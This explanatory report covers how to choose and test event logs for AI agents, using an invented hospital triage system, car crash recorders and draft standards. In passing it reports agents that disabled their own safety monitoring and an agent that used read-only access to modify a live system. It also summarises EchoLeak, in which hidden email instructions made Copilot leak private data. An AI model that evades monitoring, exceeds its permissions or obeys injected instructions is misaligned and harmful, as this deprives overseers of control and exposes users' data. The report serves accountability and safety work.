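An agent's memory can make the cause of a failure harder to find because the effect may come much later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18. Standard traces don't record how fresh a memory is. If the agent is still keeping seriously ill patients out of cubicle 6 a week after the cubicle reopened, the log needs to show when the agent stored its note about the cubicle, where the information came from, and when it used the note again.

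A log has to link what an agent did to the permissions it had at the time. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agent conversations, gives the example of an agent that is permitted to read files but uses its tools to modify a live system. The tool call could look normal to an investigator who does not know which permissions applied. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that reconstructing who authorised what becomes a legal obligation for high-risk systems.

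The list includes changes to the logging settings because they aren't always accidental. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Entries about these changes belong in a separate log that neither the agent nor its usual administrators can edit.

The team should also consider logging blocked actions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* records each decision by a guardrail (a check that stops an agent from doing certain things) as a separate step. If a guardrail stops the agent from cancelling reminders for patients with priority 2, nobody is harmed, but the team would learn from a dozen such attempts in a week that the agent often misjudges which reminders are necessary.

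### One decision in several logs

Suppose a patient waits two hours because the waiting-room agent reported that no cubicle was free. That agent's log records a request to the bed agent and the reply "none available". The bed agent's log records that its search timed out, so it never found out whether a cubicle was free. An analyst would need both logs to explain the delay.

The usual way to join them is with shared identifiers. Each step becomes a "span", a record with a start time, an end time and a status. *A²E* (2026) explains that related spans share a trace identity, and that links between parent and child spans show which operation led to which. If the request, the search and the reply all carry the same trace identifier, an investigator can put them in order within seconds. Without it, she has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when the agents exchange dozens of requests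 a minute.

The identifier has to travel with the request. A web standard, W3C Trace Context, defines a field for this, as *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) explains. Not every system uses it. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of the agents it reached. The paper says that passing on the trace context would make this direct.

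*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records every handover twice, once when an agent sends it and once when the other receives it. This lets hazard analysts detect lost messages. The triage team could set a trigger for any request to the bed agent that has no matching receipt within ten seconds.

An investigator can use identifiers to connect logs only if the logs still exist and the investigator is allowed to read them. If the bed-management company deletes its entries after a month, the waiting-room agent's log will contain an identifier for an entry that no longer exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that organisations have no shared mechanism for combining their evidence. The hospital would have to agree with both suppliers, before an accident, on how long to keep the logs and who may read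 them.

Solozobov compares how well four kinds of decision system supply six types of evidence, including the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules supply five of the six by design, while agentic systems fully supply none. In agentic systems, decisions are spread over several components, the evidence is fragmented, and it is unclear who is responsible. The comparison is theoretical, so it does not measure how often investigations of real agents fail.

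### What developers record

Developers increasingly describe these steps with a shared vocabulary from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. An April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names operations for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. It also has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and any error. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, a more recent version includes operations for planning, workflows and memory.

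Neither list includes an operation for changing permissions or logging settings, so a team that used the vocabulary as its event list would miss two of the five events in the table above. The vocabulary also omits message content by default, partly because it can contain sensitive information. Developers have to opt in to record the instructions an agent received and the text it exchanged with a model. A default log might show that the waiting-room agent called a model at 02:10 and received an answer, but not that the answer confused two patients with the same surname.

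OpenTelemetry's conventions still have the status "Development", so names may change. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools to keep using the older version by default until a stable one appears. Two components in the same hospital could therefore log the same event under different names, and a search for one name would miss events logged under the other.

According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records model calls, tool calls, handovers and guardrails by default, and developers can add other events. This gives the triage provider the sequence of steps with little effort. The provider would still have to define events such as "reminder cancelled for a patient who is still waiting", because a general toolkit can't include definitions that depend on what a reminder is for.

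Public information about what these records reveal comes mainly from incident reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents, the first it had disclosed under a new framework. Such reports would help other developers most if they named the log entries that exposed the problem. They can cover only incidents that the company noticed, so they reveal little about events missing from its logs.

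### What incident investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which information could confirm each one. They group causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, its tools and the information available. Cognitive errors come from flaws in how the agent handles information and acts on it. The paper uses "cognitive errors" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

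Investigators may need different records for each group. If the waiting-room agent ignores a patient, the cause could be a recent update, a failed connection to the triage list, or a misreading of a correct list. Checking for an update requires a change log, checking for a failed connection requires the tool's errors and its state at the time, and checking for a misreading requires the agent's inputs, outputs and any written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, so it is better treated as a clue than as proof.

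Some of this information never passes through the agent. One of their examples is an agent that operates a web browser and logs its activity as screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. In the hospital, the agent's log would not show that a technician had restarted the bed-management server ten minutes before the search timed out.

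Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information without any action by the user. Outsiders could tell from public information that the software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart would require the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning.

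Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation needs them or if the agent's work is risky from the start. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing by default. A hospital that discovers an injury eleven months later could not rely on an AI company's copy, so the triage provider would have to keep the necessary entries itself.

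### Attributing an outcome to one step

Even a complete sequence of steps may not show which one caused the harm. To find out, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if one step had gone differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* examines how to calculate this and what a log must contain for the calculation.

The paper tests its methods on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 do not affect the outcome. Step 2 retrieves a piece of information at random, and step 4 acts on it, copying the value 90% of the time and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run shown here, both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

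The investigator now draws one step again and calculates the average change in the outcome. For the steps that follow, the investigator can either make new random draws or reuse those from the original run.

| Step | Actual role | Change if later steps draw afresh | Change if later steps reuse the original draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
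| 3 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the retrieved information | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the investigator re-runs the process with fresh random draws, step 1 appears exactly as important as step 2, even though step 2 alone determines the outcome. Re-running from step 1 lets step 2 choose again, so the outcome falls to 0.5 on average, the same as when the investigator changes step 2 directly. Reusing the original draws removes this error.

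But a step can influence the outcome even when the calculation gives zero for it. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2. Step 2's direct influence and its influence through step 4 then cancel out, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 produces.

The paper also compares its measure with an existing rule, which selects the last step that still has a clear effect. The rule selected step 4 in all 60 test runs, while the new measure found that step 2 had the largest effect in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible because the rule identifies where the outcome became settled, while the measure identifies which step affected it most. A hospital that reports the cause of an accident would need to say which of the two it means.

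These results come from a chain whose answers the researcher already knew. The paper includes a detailed plan for testing whether ordinary monitoring records identify the true causes in a live, regulated system, but nobody has run that experiment.

The paper's specification lists 12 requirements, grouped into levels that build on one another:

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record needs |
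|---|---|---|
| L0 | Assess the system as a whole | The logs and documentation that the AI Act requires |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind one decision | A shared identifier; the order, type, inputs and outputs of the steps; the rule that produced the outcome |
| L2 | Re-run the decision with one step changed | The source of each random draw and its probabilities; software and hardware versions; each tool's side effects; outside data as the agent read it |
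| L3 | Defend the result against a challenge | Retention for as long as the technical documentation; a way to join records from different organisations; effects with their signs, and the share of cases with no valid result |

According to the paper, most monitoring tools already reach L1, and no provision of the AI Act requires L2. Recording where each random draw came from adds no burden if developers plan for it, but they cannot start doing it afterwards. Storing the probabilities is the most burdensome requirement. The paper's estimates of these burdens come from reasoning, and no provider has tried to meet the specification.

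Fixing the obvious settings does not guarantee that a run will repeat. The paper cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random variation turned off. It gave 80 different answers because changes in server load affected the calculations. An investigator who re-ran the waiting-room agent on a different server could mistake such variation for the effect of the step she had changed.

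The specification only partly fits the triage example because its step types cover model calls, tools, retrieval, memory and branches, but not human decisions. Investigators can re-run a model, but they cannot return a nurse to the same busy evening and show her a different proposal. They also should not re-run a tool that changes a real patient's care. Even an L2 record might therefore show why the software proposed a 4 but not whether the nurse would have accepted a 2. To understand her part, investigators would need the interaction records described at the start of this section.

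### Can the team list an agent's hazards in advance?

The triage software has one job, so the team can list the ways it might go wrong. Because an agent may receive almost any instruction, one objection is that nobody can list its hazards in advance. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left it unusable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) predicts that activity logs will reveal novel behaviours, which implies that developers would not have foreseen them all.

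The objection is right about sequences of steps, since even six tools used in any order over 20 steps allow 6^20 possibilities, more than three quadrillion. But hazard analysis can start from losses and control actions instead, as STPA does, and both lists can be short even if the tasks are open-ended. The waiting-room agent can harm a patient only through what its tools change, what it fails to do, or what it tells people and other agents. The team can check each tool for the four kinds of unsafe control action.

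This works less well for general tools such as "run code", which can have almost any effect, than for tools such as "cancel reminder", which has only one. A log entry showing only that code ran is of little use, so the team would have to log the results, such as which files changed, which messages went out and which patient records the code altered. The team could also decide that a waiting-room agent doesn't need to run code, which would remove both the hazard and the events to log.

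A short list of tools does not show which uses are dangerous either. Cancelling a reminder is correct if the patient has gone for an X-ray but dangerous if she is still in the waiting room. The team may not think of this difference until someone is harmed. If each log entry already includes the patient's location, the team can then write a new rule and apply it to last year's cancellations.

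## How can developers find out what the list is missing?

The patient's location was useful in the last example because the system had already stored it. When a fact is missing from every entry, as the time of the nurse's notes is, the team can't tell from the log alone that it is missing. They have to compare the log with something outside it, such as a past accident, a fault they caused on purpose, a witness's account, or a complaint.

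### Replaying past incidents and near misses

The team can start with cases from its own hospital or others where it already knows what happened. For each case, it writes out the entries that the current event list would have produced. It then asks whether any entry would have warned somebody in time, and whether an investigator could have worked out from the entries what went wrong.

Suppose the invented triage team replays 12 old cases. In one, a receptionist had mistakenly created two records for a man having a heart attack. Staff entered his repeat measurements in one record while the timer ran in the other. A nurse who received the timer's alert would have found that a colleague had just measured him, and might have ignored the alert. Each record held only one set of readings, so the trigger for a worsening patient would not have fired. The team's list had no event for two open records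 with the same name and date of birth.

After a near miss, the team can also ask what prevented the harm. If a hospital porter happened to notice that a patient had turned grey, the harm was avoided by luck, and a list that covers only the official safeguards would not include what the porter noticed.

Hindsight makes this test too easy. Once the team knows the cause, it will spot the one overdue measurement that mattered, but in the invented department that entry would be one of about 10,000 a year. The team should also count how many similar entries staff would have seen on the same day. Before writing the list, it should set some cases aside for the test, because the list will fit the cases that shaped it.

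A team with no past incidents to study can invent plausible ones. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes how the British research company TRL did this for recorders in self-driving vehicles. Collision investigators sorted the available data into must-have and nice-to-have items, and TRL then wrote plausible incidents to show why an investigator would need each priority item. Invented incidents are better for finding items that serve no purpose than for finding missing ones, because the people who imagine the incident usually have the list in mind.

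### Injecting faults

In fault injection, developers deliberately cause a fault in a test copy of the system, with no real patients, and then check what the log contains. The table shows five such tests with invented results.

| Fault | Entry the team expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the blood pressure monitor | Missing reading | The entry appears |
| Make the monitor repeat its last reading for ten minutes | None, because nobody had thought of it | The log shows a steady, normal blood pressure |
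| Send one patient's readings to another patient's record | None | Two entries that look ordinary |
| Delay a proposal by two minutes | No proposal within the expected time | The entry appears, but only once the proposal has arrived |
| Stop the timer for repeat measurements | No more confirmations that the timer is running | The confirmations continue, because a separate program sends them |

The frozen reading and the mixed-up patients are missing from the event list. In the last two rows, the right event is on the list but its trigger does not work, so a reviewer who only read the list would have approved both.

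The team can avoid testing only the faults that come to mind by using the questions from the study of the mammography robot and making each flow of information missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Eight flows would give 40 tests, which software can repeat after every update. These tests cannot reproduce a nurse's tiredness, but the team can stage a shift with actors and ask one of them to accept every proposal.

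A log that reveals 34 of the 40 faults may not reveal 85% of real problems, because some faults are more common than others and one of the six it missed could happen every week. Staging an uneventful shift is also useful, because it shows which entries appear when nothing is wrong.

### Reconstructing a case from the logs alone

People who built a system know things that its logs do not contain, so a stricter test is to give the log entries and documentation to someone who neither built the system nor saw the case. This reader writes down what the software received, what it proposed, what staff did, and in what order. The team then compares the account with an observer's notes from the time or with staff members' memories.

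For each question, the reader can be right, wrong or unable to tell. A wrong answer is worse than being unable to tell, because an investigator would act on it. In a night-shift case, for example, the reader might blame the software for ignoring chest pain that the nurse typed in only after the proposal. One such case would show the team that it needs to log when each note was entered, possibly before any patient comes to harm.

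The sample has to include the case, though. If nurses request one proposal in five before typing their notes, ten random cases have an 89% chance of including at least one such request (1 − 0.8^10). If they do it for one in 100, the chance is about 10%. The team can improve its odds by adding cases from nights, shift changes and other times when people are likely to depart from the routine. If several companies' logs record an AI agent's work, the reader should receive only the logs that a real investigator could obtain.

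When no observer was present, two readers can separately reconstruct what happened from the log. If their accounts differ, the log is ambiguous, even though nobody knows which is right. Matching accounts may still be wrong because both readers made the same wrong assumption.

### Comparing the log with complaints and other reports

Developers can also test the list against reports from outside the system, such as complaints, staff incident reports, legal claims and diagnoses from the wards. They look up each case in the log. If a trigger fired, the list covered that case. If the log has ordinary entries for the case but no trigger fired, they may be able to write a new trigger using data they already collect. If the log lacks the relevant facts, the software needs a new way to detect them.

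Developers can also use the overlap between two sources to estimate roughly how many hazardous situations both missed. Suppose that in one year the team finds 120 hazardous situations through the log, and ward staff report 30, of which 18 are among the 120. The team therefore found 60% of the staff-reported situations through the log. If it also found 60% of the situations that staff did not report, the 120 are 60% of the total, which is about 200. The log and the staff reports together cover 132, so both sources missed about 68.

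The estimate is probably too low, because a patient who collapses is likely to appear in both sources, while one who slowly gets worse may appear in neither. Complaints have a similar bias. Patients who need an interpreter may find it harder to complain, and in the earlier example they were the group most often given too low a priority.

### What 250 software failures revealed

In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) made this kind of comparison for five widely used programs: the web server Apache, the web proxy Squid, the database PostgreSQL, the version control system SVN and the GNU Coreutils. They drew a random sample of 250 from 2,246 failures that users had reported and developers had fixed within five years. Four inspectors spent four months tracing the failures from cause to symptom, with two inspectors working separately on each. They then checked whether the program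 would have written any log message along the way under its default settings.

In 142 cases, or 57%, it would not have. The table shows how this depended on what the program did with the error.

| What the program did | Failures | With a relevant log message |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the error and stopped | 113 | 102 |
| Detected the error, handled it wrongly and continued | 41 | 6 |
| Did not detect the error | 96 | 0 |
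| Total | 250 | 108 |

Programs that stopped almost always left a message, while those that continued after mishandling an error rarely did. This should worry the triage team, because the log will probably record a crash but may show nothing when the software replaces a missing blood pressure with a standard value and keeps running.

The 142 silent failures also differ in how hard they would have been to log. In 46 of them, the program had already detected the error, and the developers only had to add a message. In another 39, a routine check, such as whether a request had returned an error, would have caught the failure. The other 57 would have required a check specific to what the program was supposed to do. Hazard analysis is most useful for these 57, because a general tool cannot detect that a 4 is wrong for a seriously ill patient.

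For the easier part, Yuan and colleagues built a tool called Errlog that adds messages automatically. It covered 79% of the failure conditions in the sample and slowed the programs by 1.4%. In a trial with 20 programmers, the added messages cut the time to diagnose a failure by 60.7%. In the sample, failures without a message took about 2.2 times as long to resolve, although some may have been harder to begin with. One Squid failure took 45 rounds of discussion between the user and the developers. The developers found the cause only after they added a message for an error that the program was already detecting.

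The share of unexplained failures could be higher than 57%, because the researchers counted any related message as a success without judging whether it was useful. The sample also contains only failures that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. All five programs are open-source and written in C or C++, so the percentage may not apply to a hospital's AI system.

*ComplianceAtlas*, a recent paper on AI systems, sorts logging faults into five types: missing events, entries with missing fields, short retention, manual or sampled recording, and entries that investigators cannot link to a version of the system. Two experts examined 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems and found 37 gaps in logging, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Seven of the nine systems had gaps in more than one area.

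Questionnaires show only what a company says it logs. The triage provider could state in good faith that it logs all relevant events, and the night-shift problem would remain. In tests, the paper's automatic tool made no errors in identifying retention periods that were too short, because it only had to compare the stated period with the legal minimum of six months. To identify missing events, it needs a list of mandatory categories, which the AI Act does not provide for most high-risk systems.

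Other recent papers give single examples, such as the company that could trace usage only to a customer's organisation. Neither these papers nor *ComplianceAtlas* measures how often an AI system's log fails to explain a reported failure. The 2012 design could be repeated with AI agents, using the failures users report and the logs the agents kept.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

None of these tests indicates when the team can stop looking. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, offers some help. It uses the cases the team has already reviewed to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind it has never seen:

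chance of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose the triage team has reviewed 50 hazardous situations and sorted them by cause. The counts are invented.

| Kind of hazardous situation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody repeated the measurements in time | 20 |
| The software proposed a priority without a blood pressure reading | 12 |
| The nurse accepted a low priority when the department was crowded | 8 |
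| Three other kinds, seen twice each | 6 |
| Four other kinds, seen once each | 4 |
| Total | 50 |

Four kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 4/50, or 8%. This works because we can take out each of the 50 cases in turn and treat it as the next to arrive. That case would be of a new kind only if none of the other 49 shared its kind, which is true of exactly four cases.

About 16 of the next 200 hazardous situations would then be of kinds the team had not seen among the first 50. Several of the 16 might share a cause, so the number of new kinds could be much smaller. For the counts in the table, a standard approximation gives the estimate a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true chance that a situation is of a new kind could be close to zero or as high as 20%.

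The formula assumes that each case is drawn independently from a mix of kinds that stays the same. Hospital cases are not fully independent. For example, five overdue measurements from one crowded evening may all have the same cause. Such clusters make the estimate too low, because kinds that would have appeared once appear several times.

It also assumes that the 50 cases are representative of all hazardous situations. If the team found them through the log, they could not include kinds that the log cannot detect. The 8% would then be the chance that the next *logged* case is of a new kind, which may be a poor measure of the gaps in the list. Adding cases from complaints and ward reports makes the sample more representative, though still not complete.

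The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the cases. If it put all 50 under "patient waited too long", no kind would appear only once and the estimate would be zero. Before counting, the team should define the kinds so that each would need a different event or trigger.

A change to the system breaks the assumption of a stable mix. Suppose nurses begin to dictate their notes to an AI transcription tool, which makes transcription errors possible for the first time. The 50 old cases don't show how often these errors will happen, so the formula would still give 8% even if they became the most common cause. The team has to start a new count. If 4 of the first 10 cases after the change are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40%. This is very rough, but it better reflects how little the team knows about the changed system.

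A sample can miss some kinds of hazardous situations even if the system is stable and no kind appears only once. For example, a kind that makes up 2% of hazardous situations has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50 (0.98^50). The estimate also ignores severity, and the rarest kind may be the most dangerous.

### How US crash recorders fell short

Most cars contain an event data recorder, which holds recent readings in a buffer and saves them when a crash is severe enough. US federal law does not require a recorder but sets minimum requirements for cars that have one, according to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the road safety regulator NHTSA. An estimated 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met those requirements.

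In 2004, NHTSA proposed that recorders keep eight seconds of data from before a crash. After public comments, it reduced this to five seconds in 2006, because recording more could overload the recorder's processor and lose the data. Twice a second, the recorders had to save the speed, the throttle position and whether the driver was braking.

Congress ordered a study in 2015 to find out how much recorded time before a crash investigators needed. Researchers at Virginia Tech first examined data from existing recorders. The recorders had missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. The researchers counted the start as missed if the steering wheel was already off centre five seconds before the crash. This count may include some drivers who were following a bend, but it may also leave out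 some drivers who were steering, because some older recorders did not register steering movements below 16 degrees.

The recorders could therefore show that the record began too late, but not by how much. To find out, the researchers measured how long drivers' actions lasted, using data from two independent studies in which cars had recorded ordinary driving continuously over millions of trips.

| Situation | Time that covers half of cases | Time that covers 90% of cases |
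|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash | 4.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Intersection crash | 12.6–15.1 seconds | 16.0–18.6 seconds |
| Leaving the lane and recovering | 3.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

NHTSA chose 20 seconds based on these figures. It also raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10, because a driver can press and release the brake between two readings half a second apart.

The engineering association SAE International objected that the study relied on older cars without modern safety features, had steering data for only a few crashes, and measured what drivers did instead of what caused the crash. General Motors considered eight seconds more than sufficient. NHTSA replied that driver error often causes crashes, so explaining them requires a record of what drivers did. It acknowledged that the 20-second figure depends heavily on intersection cases, and that 12.3 seconds would cover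 90% of the others.

The study makes a strong case that 5 seconds was too short to contain the whole sequence. It gives weaker support for the claim that investigators will reach better conclusions with 20 seconds, because it did not test that claim. Researchers could test it with a blind reconstruction in which one group of investigators receives 5 seconds of data and another receives 20 seconds from the same crashes.

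A longer recording also doesn't help if the crash never triggers the recorder. Chen and Hynd explain that the recorder is usually triggered only by a crash severe enough to deploy the air bags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. Some commenters on the US proposal asked for a trigger that would catch such crashes, and the National Transportation Safety Board said that investigators would need more types of data to understand crashes involving driver assistance systems. The 2024 rule changed only the recording duration and sampling rate, and NHTSA treated additional types of data as outside the rule's scope.

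No car has to meet the new requirement yet. The 2024 rule set a deadline of 1 September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, replaced it with a gradual schedule. A quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from 1 September 2028, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Manufacturers had argued that they needed more memory and backup power, and that some might have to switch off their recorders, which the law allows. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety opposed the delay because it considered the changes minor and road deaths historically high.

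NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle, but could not calculate how many lives the extra data would save. By the time all large manufacturers have to comply, 27 years will have passed since the proposal for eight seconds. Software providers can usually change a recording window much faster, but they find it just as difficult to prove the value of data nobody has collected yet.

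### The fixed event list for automated driving

The recorder in a self-driving car has a different task. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads. Its recorder has to make it possible to determine how the system and the driver interacted, and the regulation prescribes the events for every manufacturer:

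- the driver or the system switches automated driving on or off, including by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", for example because the driver has not responded
- the car detects a collision, or the crash recorder's trigger fires
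- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure
- a lane change starts, ends or is aborted
- the car starts or finishes crossing a lane marking intentionally

Each entry needs the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and a time accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. A crash recorder saves a few seconds of continuous readings, while this log holds dated entries that can go back much further. Together they can show who was in control and how the car moved.

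Unlike the AI Act's three broad purposes, a fixed list prevents a manufacturer from omitting requests to take over because it judged them unimportant in its own analysis, and lets investigators compare cars from different companies. But nearly all the events on the list record what the system did or detected. If the system fails to detect a stopped motorcycle and passes within centimetres of it, there may be no emergency manoeuvre or detected collision, and so no entry. The triage software likewise doesn't detect its error when it proposes a 4 for a patient who needs a 2.

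The list also leaves out some totals. Manufacturers must record every aborted lane change, but must store the start and end of a lane change only if it happens shortly before certain other events, such as a collision. The required entries alone are therefore not enough to calculate what share of lane changes the system aborts.

Changing the list requires an international amendment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), one such amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The version in force since January 2023 includes events for lane changes, so in this case the list and the system changed together.

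The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted broader rules, covering fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July as draft Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles will need a recorder for safety-relevant data and that manufacturers will have to monitor performance continuously after release.

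GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Images could show a motorcycle that the system failed to detect, which a list of the system's own actions cannot. But they would be saved only around a trigger, so near misses that triggered nothing would go unrecorded. Continuous monitoring could help find these near misses if manufacturers also examine journeys on which nothing seemed to happen.

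### Cases that leave no trace

Every test described here needs some evidence that a case occurred. A patient with a 4 might get tired of waiting, go home and suffer lasting damage that he never connects with the visit. The log would contain an ordinary entry for his departure, no ward would admit him and he would not complain. If this happened to 50 people a year, the replays, injected faults, reconstructions and comparison with complaints could all produce the same results as if it had happened to none.

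The hospital can create a new source by phoning a random sample of patients a week after their visit, but it needs many calls to show that a harm is rare. If it makes 100 calls and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a problem that common has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 calls. In the invented department with 100,000 patients a year, that would be 3,000 people. To lower that limit to 100 people, the hospital would have to make about 3,000 calls and find no harm.

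Also, patients can report only what they know. If someone in the waiting room read the note on the triage screen about a woman's violent partner without her knowing, she would honestly tell the caller that nothing had gone wrong.

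## What have standards bodies proposed for reassessing the list?

Fault injection, blind reconstruction and follow-up calls test an event list at one point in time. A few months later, the triage software may have a new screen and the hospital may have new staff, so a list that passed every test may have gaps. Several standards bodies have therefore proposed that, after release, organisations reassess which events they log, but they differ on who should do it, how often, and on what evidence.

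### The reassessment clause in prEN 18229-1

CEN's logging draft covers reassessment in clause 5.3.2, "Continual reassessment of events to log". The clause is under the heading "Requirements for identifying events to log", so it probably contains at least one requirement and not only advice. The free sample of the draft ends before the clause, so only people who buy the draft or sit on a standards committee can read it. The clause must be short, because the contents list of CEN's German edition shows 5.3.1, 5.3.2 and 5.4.1 all starting on the same page. It probably doesn't contain a detailed procedure.

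The word "continual" does not specify how often to review the list. ISO 14001 (2015), a standard on environmental management, says in an annex that "continual" allows interruptions and "continuous" does not. On that reading, the triage team could comply by reviewing its list every quarter. But *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), a draft from the same European committee as the logging draft, lists "continuous learning" and "continual learning" as synonyms, so the distinction may not hold in the logging draft either.

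A note to the draft's definition of an event supports reassessment after release because it extends the detection of events to "post-market surveillance and user feedback loops". The draft also requires logs to follow pre-defined criteria. The list can still change after release if this means the criteria must be defined before the event rather than before the release. For example, a trigger that the triage team adds in March would then be pre-defined for every patient who arrives after that.

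### Shifting relevance in ISO/IEC 24970

The introduction to CEN's edition of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 gives the clearest reason for reassessing a list: an event's relevance emerges only in use and then keeps changing. But an introduction contains no requirements, and none of the draft's headings concerns reassessment. The nearest requirement is that the technical documentation recommend how often to monitor and log relevant events. That frequency determines how often the triage software checks for overdue measurements, but not how often the team reviews whether they are still the right thing to check for.

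The draft leads to reassessment indirectly. It ties the choice of events to risk, so a list based on an outdated view of the risk no longer meets the draft's requirements. A provider that updates its risk assessment should therefore reconsider the list too. But the draft's clauses on choosing and documenting events set no date for this, and a provider could easily update the risk assessment and forget the list.

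The draft also describes organisations that collect logs from similar AI systems on the market and use them to improve their own. The triage provider could learn more from a hospital with a different event list than from one with the same list, whose logs would have the same gaps as its own.

The introduction leaves open whether a system could adapt its own logging. Some software already does this in a limited way, logging more often during a cyberattack by following a rule that people wrote. A system that chose its own new events to log would go further, and it could react within minutes. For example, it might start saving the time of each nurse's notes after finding an odd pattern in the night's proposals.

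The software could also stop recording a type of event that rarely seems to matter, and strokes with mild early symptoms are rare. An auditor would have the added problem of finding out what the system was recording on a given evening. A cautious arrangement would let the software add events for a limited time but require a person to approve every removal. The extra entries would use some storage and reduce privacy somewhat, but a mistaken removal could lose evidence permanently.

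### The feedback loop in prEN 18228

Clause 12 of the draft *AI Risk Management*, about three pages long, covers "Pre-market and post-market activities". It has a general part, followed by steps for collecting information, reviewing it, and acting on it. Elsewhere, the draft describes risk management as a process "requiring regular systematic review and updating", and says the purpose of post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

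The free sample of the European draft contains only the headings of clause 12, but they closely match those of clause 10 in ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The draft also takes one of its definitions from ISO 14971. That standard is therefore a reasonable guide to what the three steps could involve, although the European wording may differ.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer collects information from production, users, the people who install and maintain the device, suppliers and public sources. It then reviews this information for previously unrecognised hazards, risks that are no longer acceptable, and changes in the state of the art. If the information is relevant to safety, the manufacturer decides whether to assess the risks again, considers action on devices already in use, and records its decisions.

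None of these steps mentions an event list. A team can adapt the loop to logging by adding a question to each step, as in this invented example from the triage system.

| Step | Question about the event list | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Which sources could reveal a case that the log misses? | A ward reports a patient in shock whom the software had ranked 4 |
| Review it | Did the log contain the events that led to the case, and did a trigger fire? | The log has a normal blood pressure, but not the size of the cuff, which was too small for her arm and gave a reading that was too high |
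| Act on it | Should the team add, change or remove an event? | The team considers a field for cuff size, or a larger cuff at every desk |

The team learned about the cuff only because a ward outside the system reported what happened to the patient, so the collection step has to include reports from outside the team's own log.

The response to a problem also produces events to log. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains guiding questions for companies that use language models to select job applicants, and many of the questions would suit a hospital. One is how the company logs a deployer's decision to suspend the system. Another is what would prove that the suspension came "without undue delay", such as the time between the first log entry flagging a risk and the entry for the suspension. Others cover investigating a serious incident and preserving raw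 logs and copies of the model unaltered.

These entries would help at the next reassessment. Suppose the hospital took three weeks to suspend the triage system after the first warning because the warning went to an inbox nobody read. The event list already contained the right event, and a second warning to the same inbox would not help.

### Rules from NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and EASA

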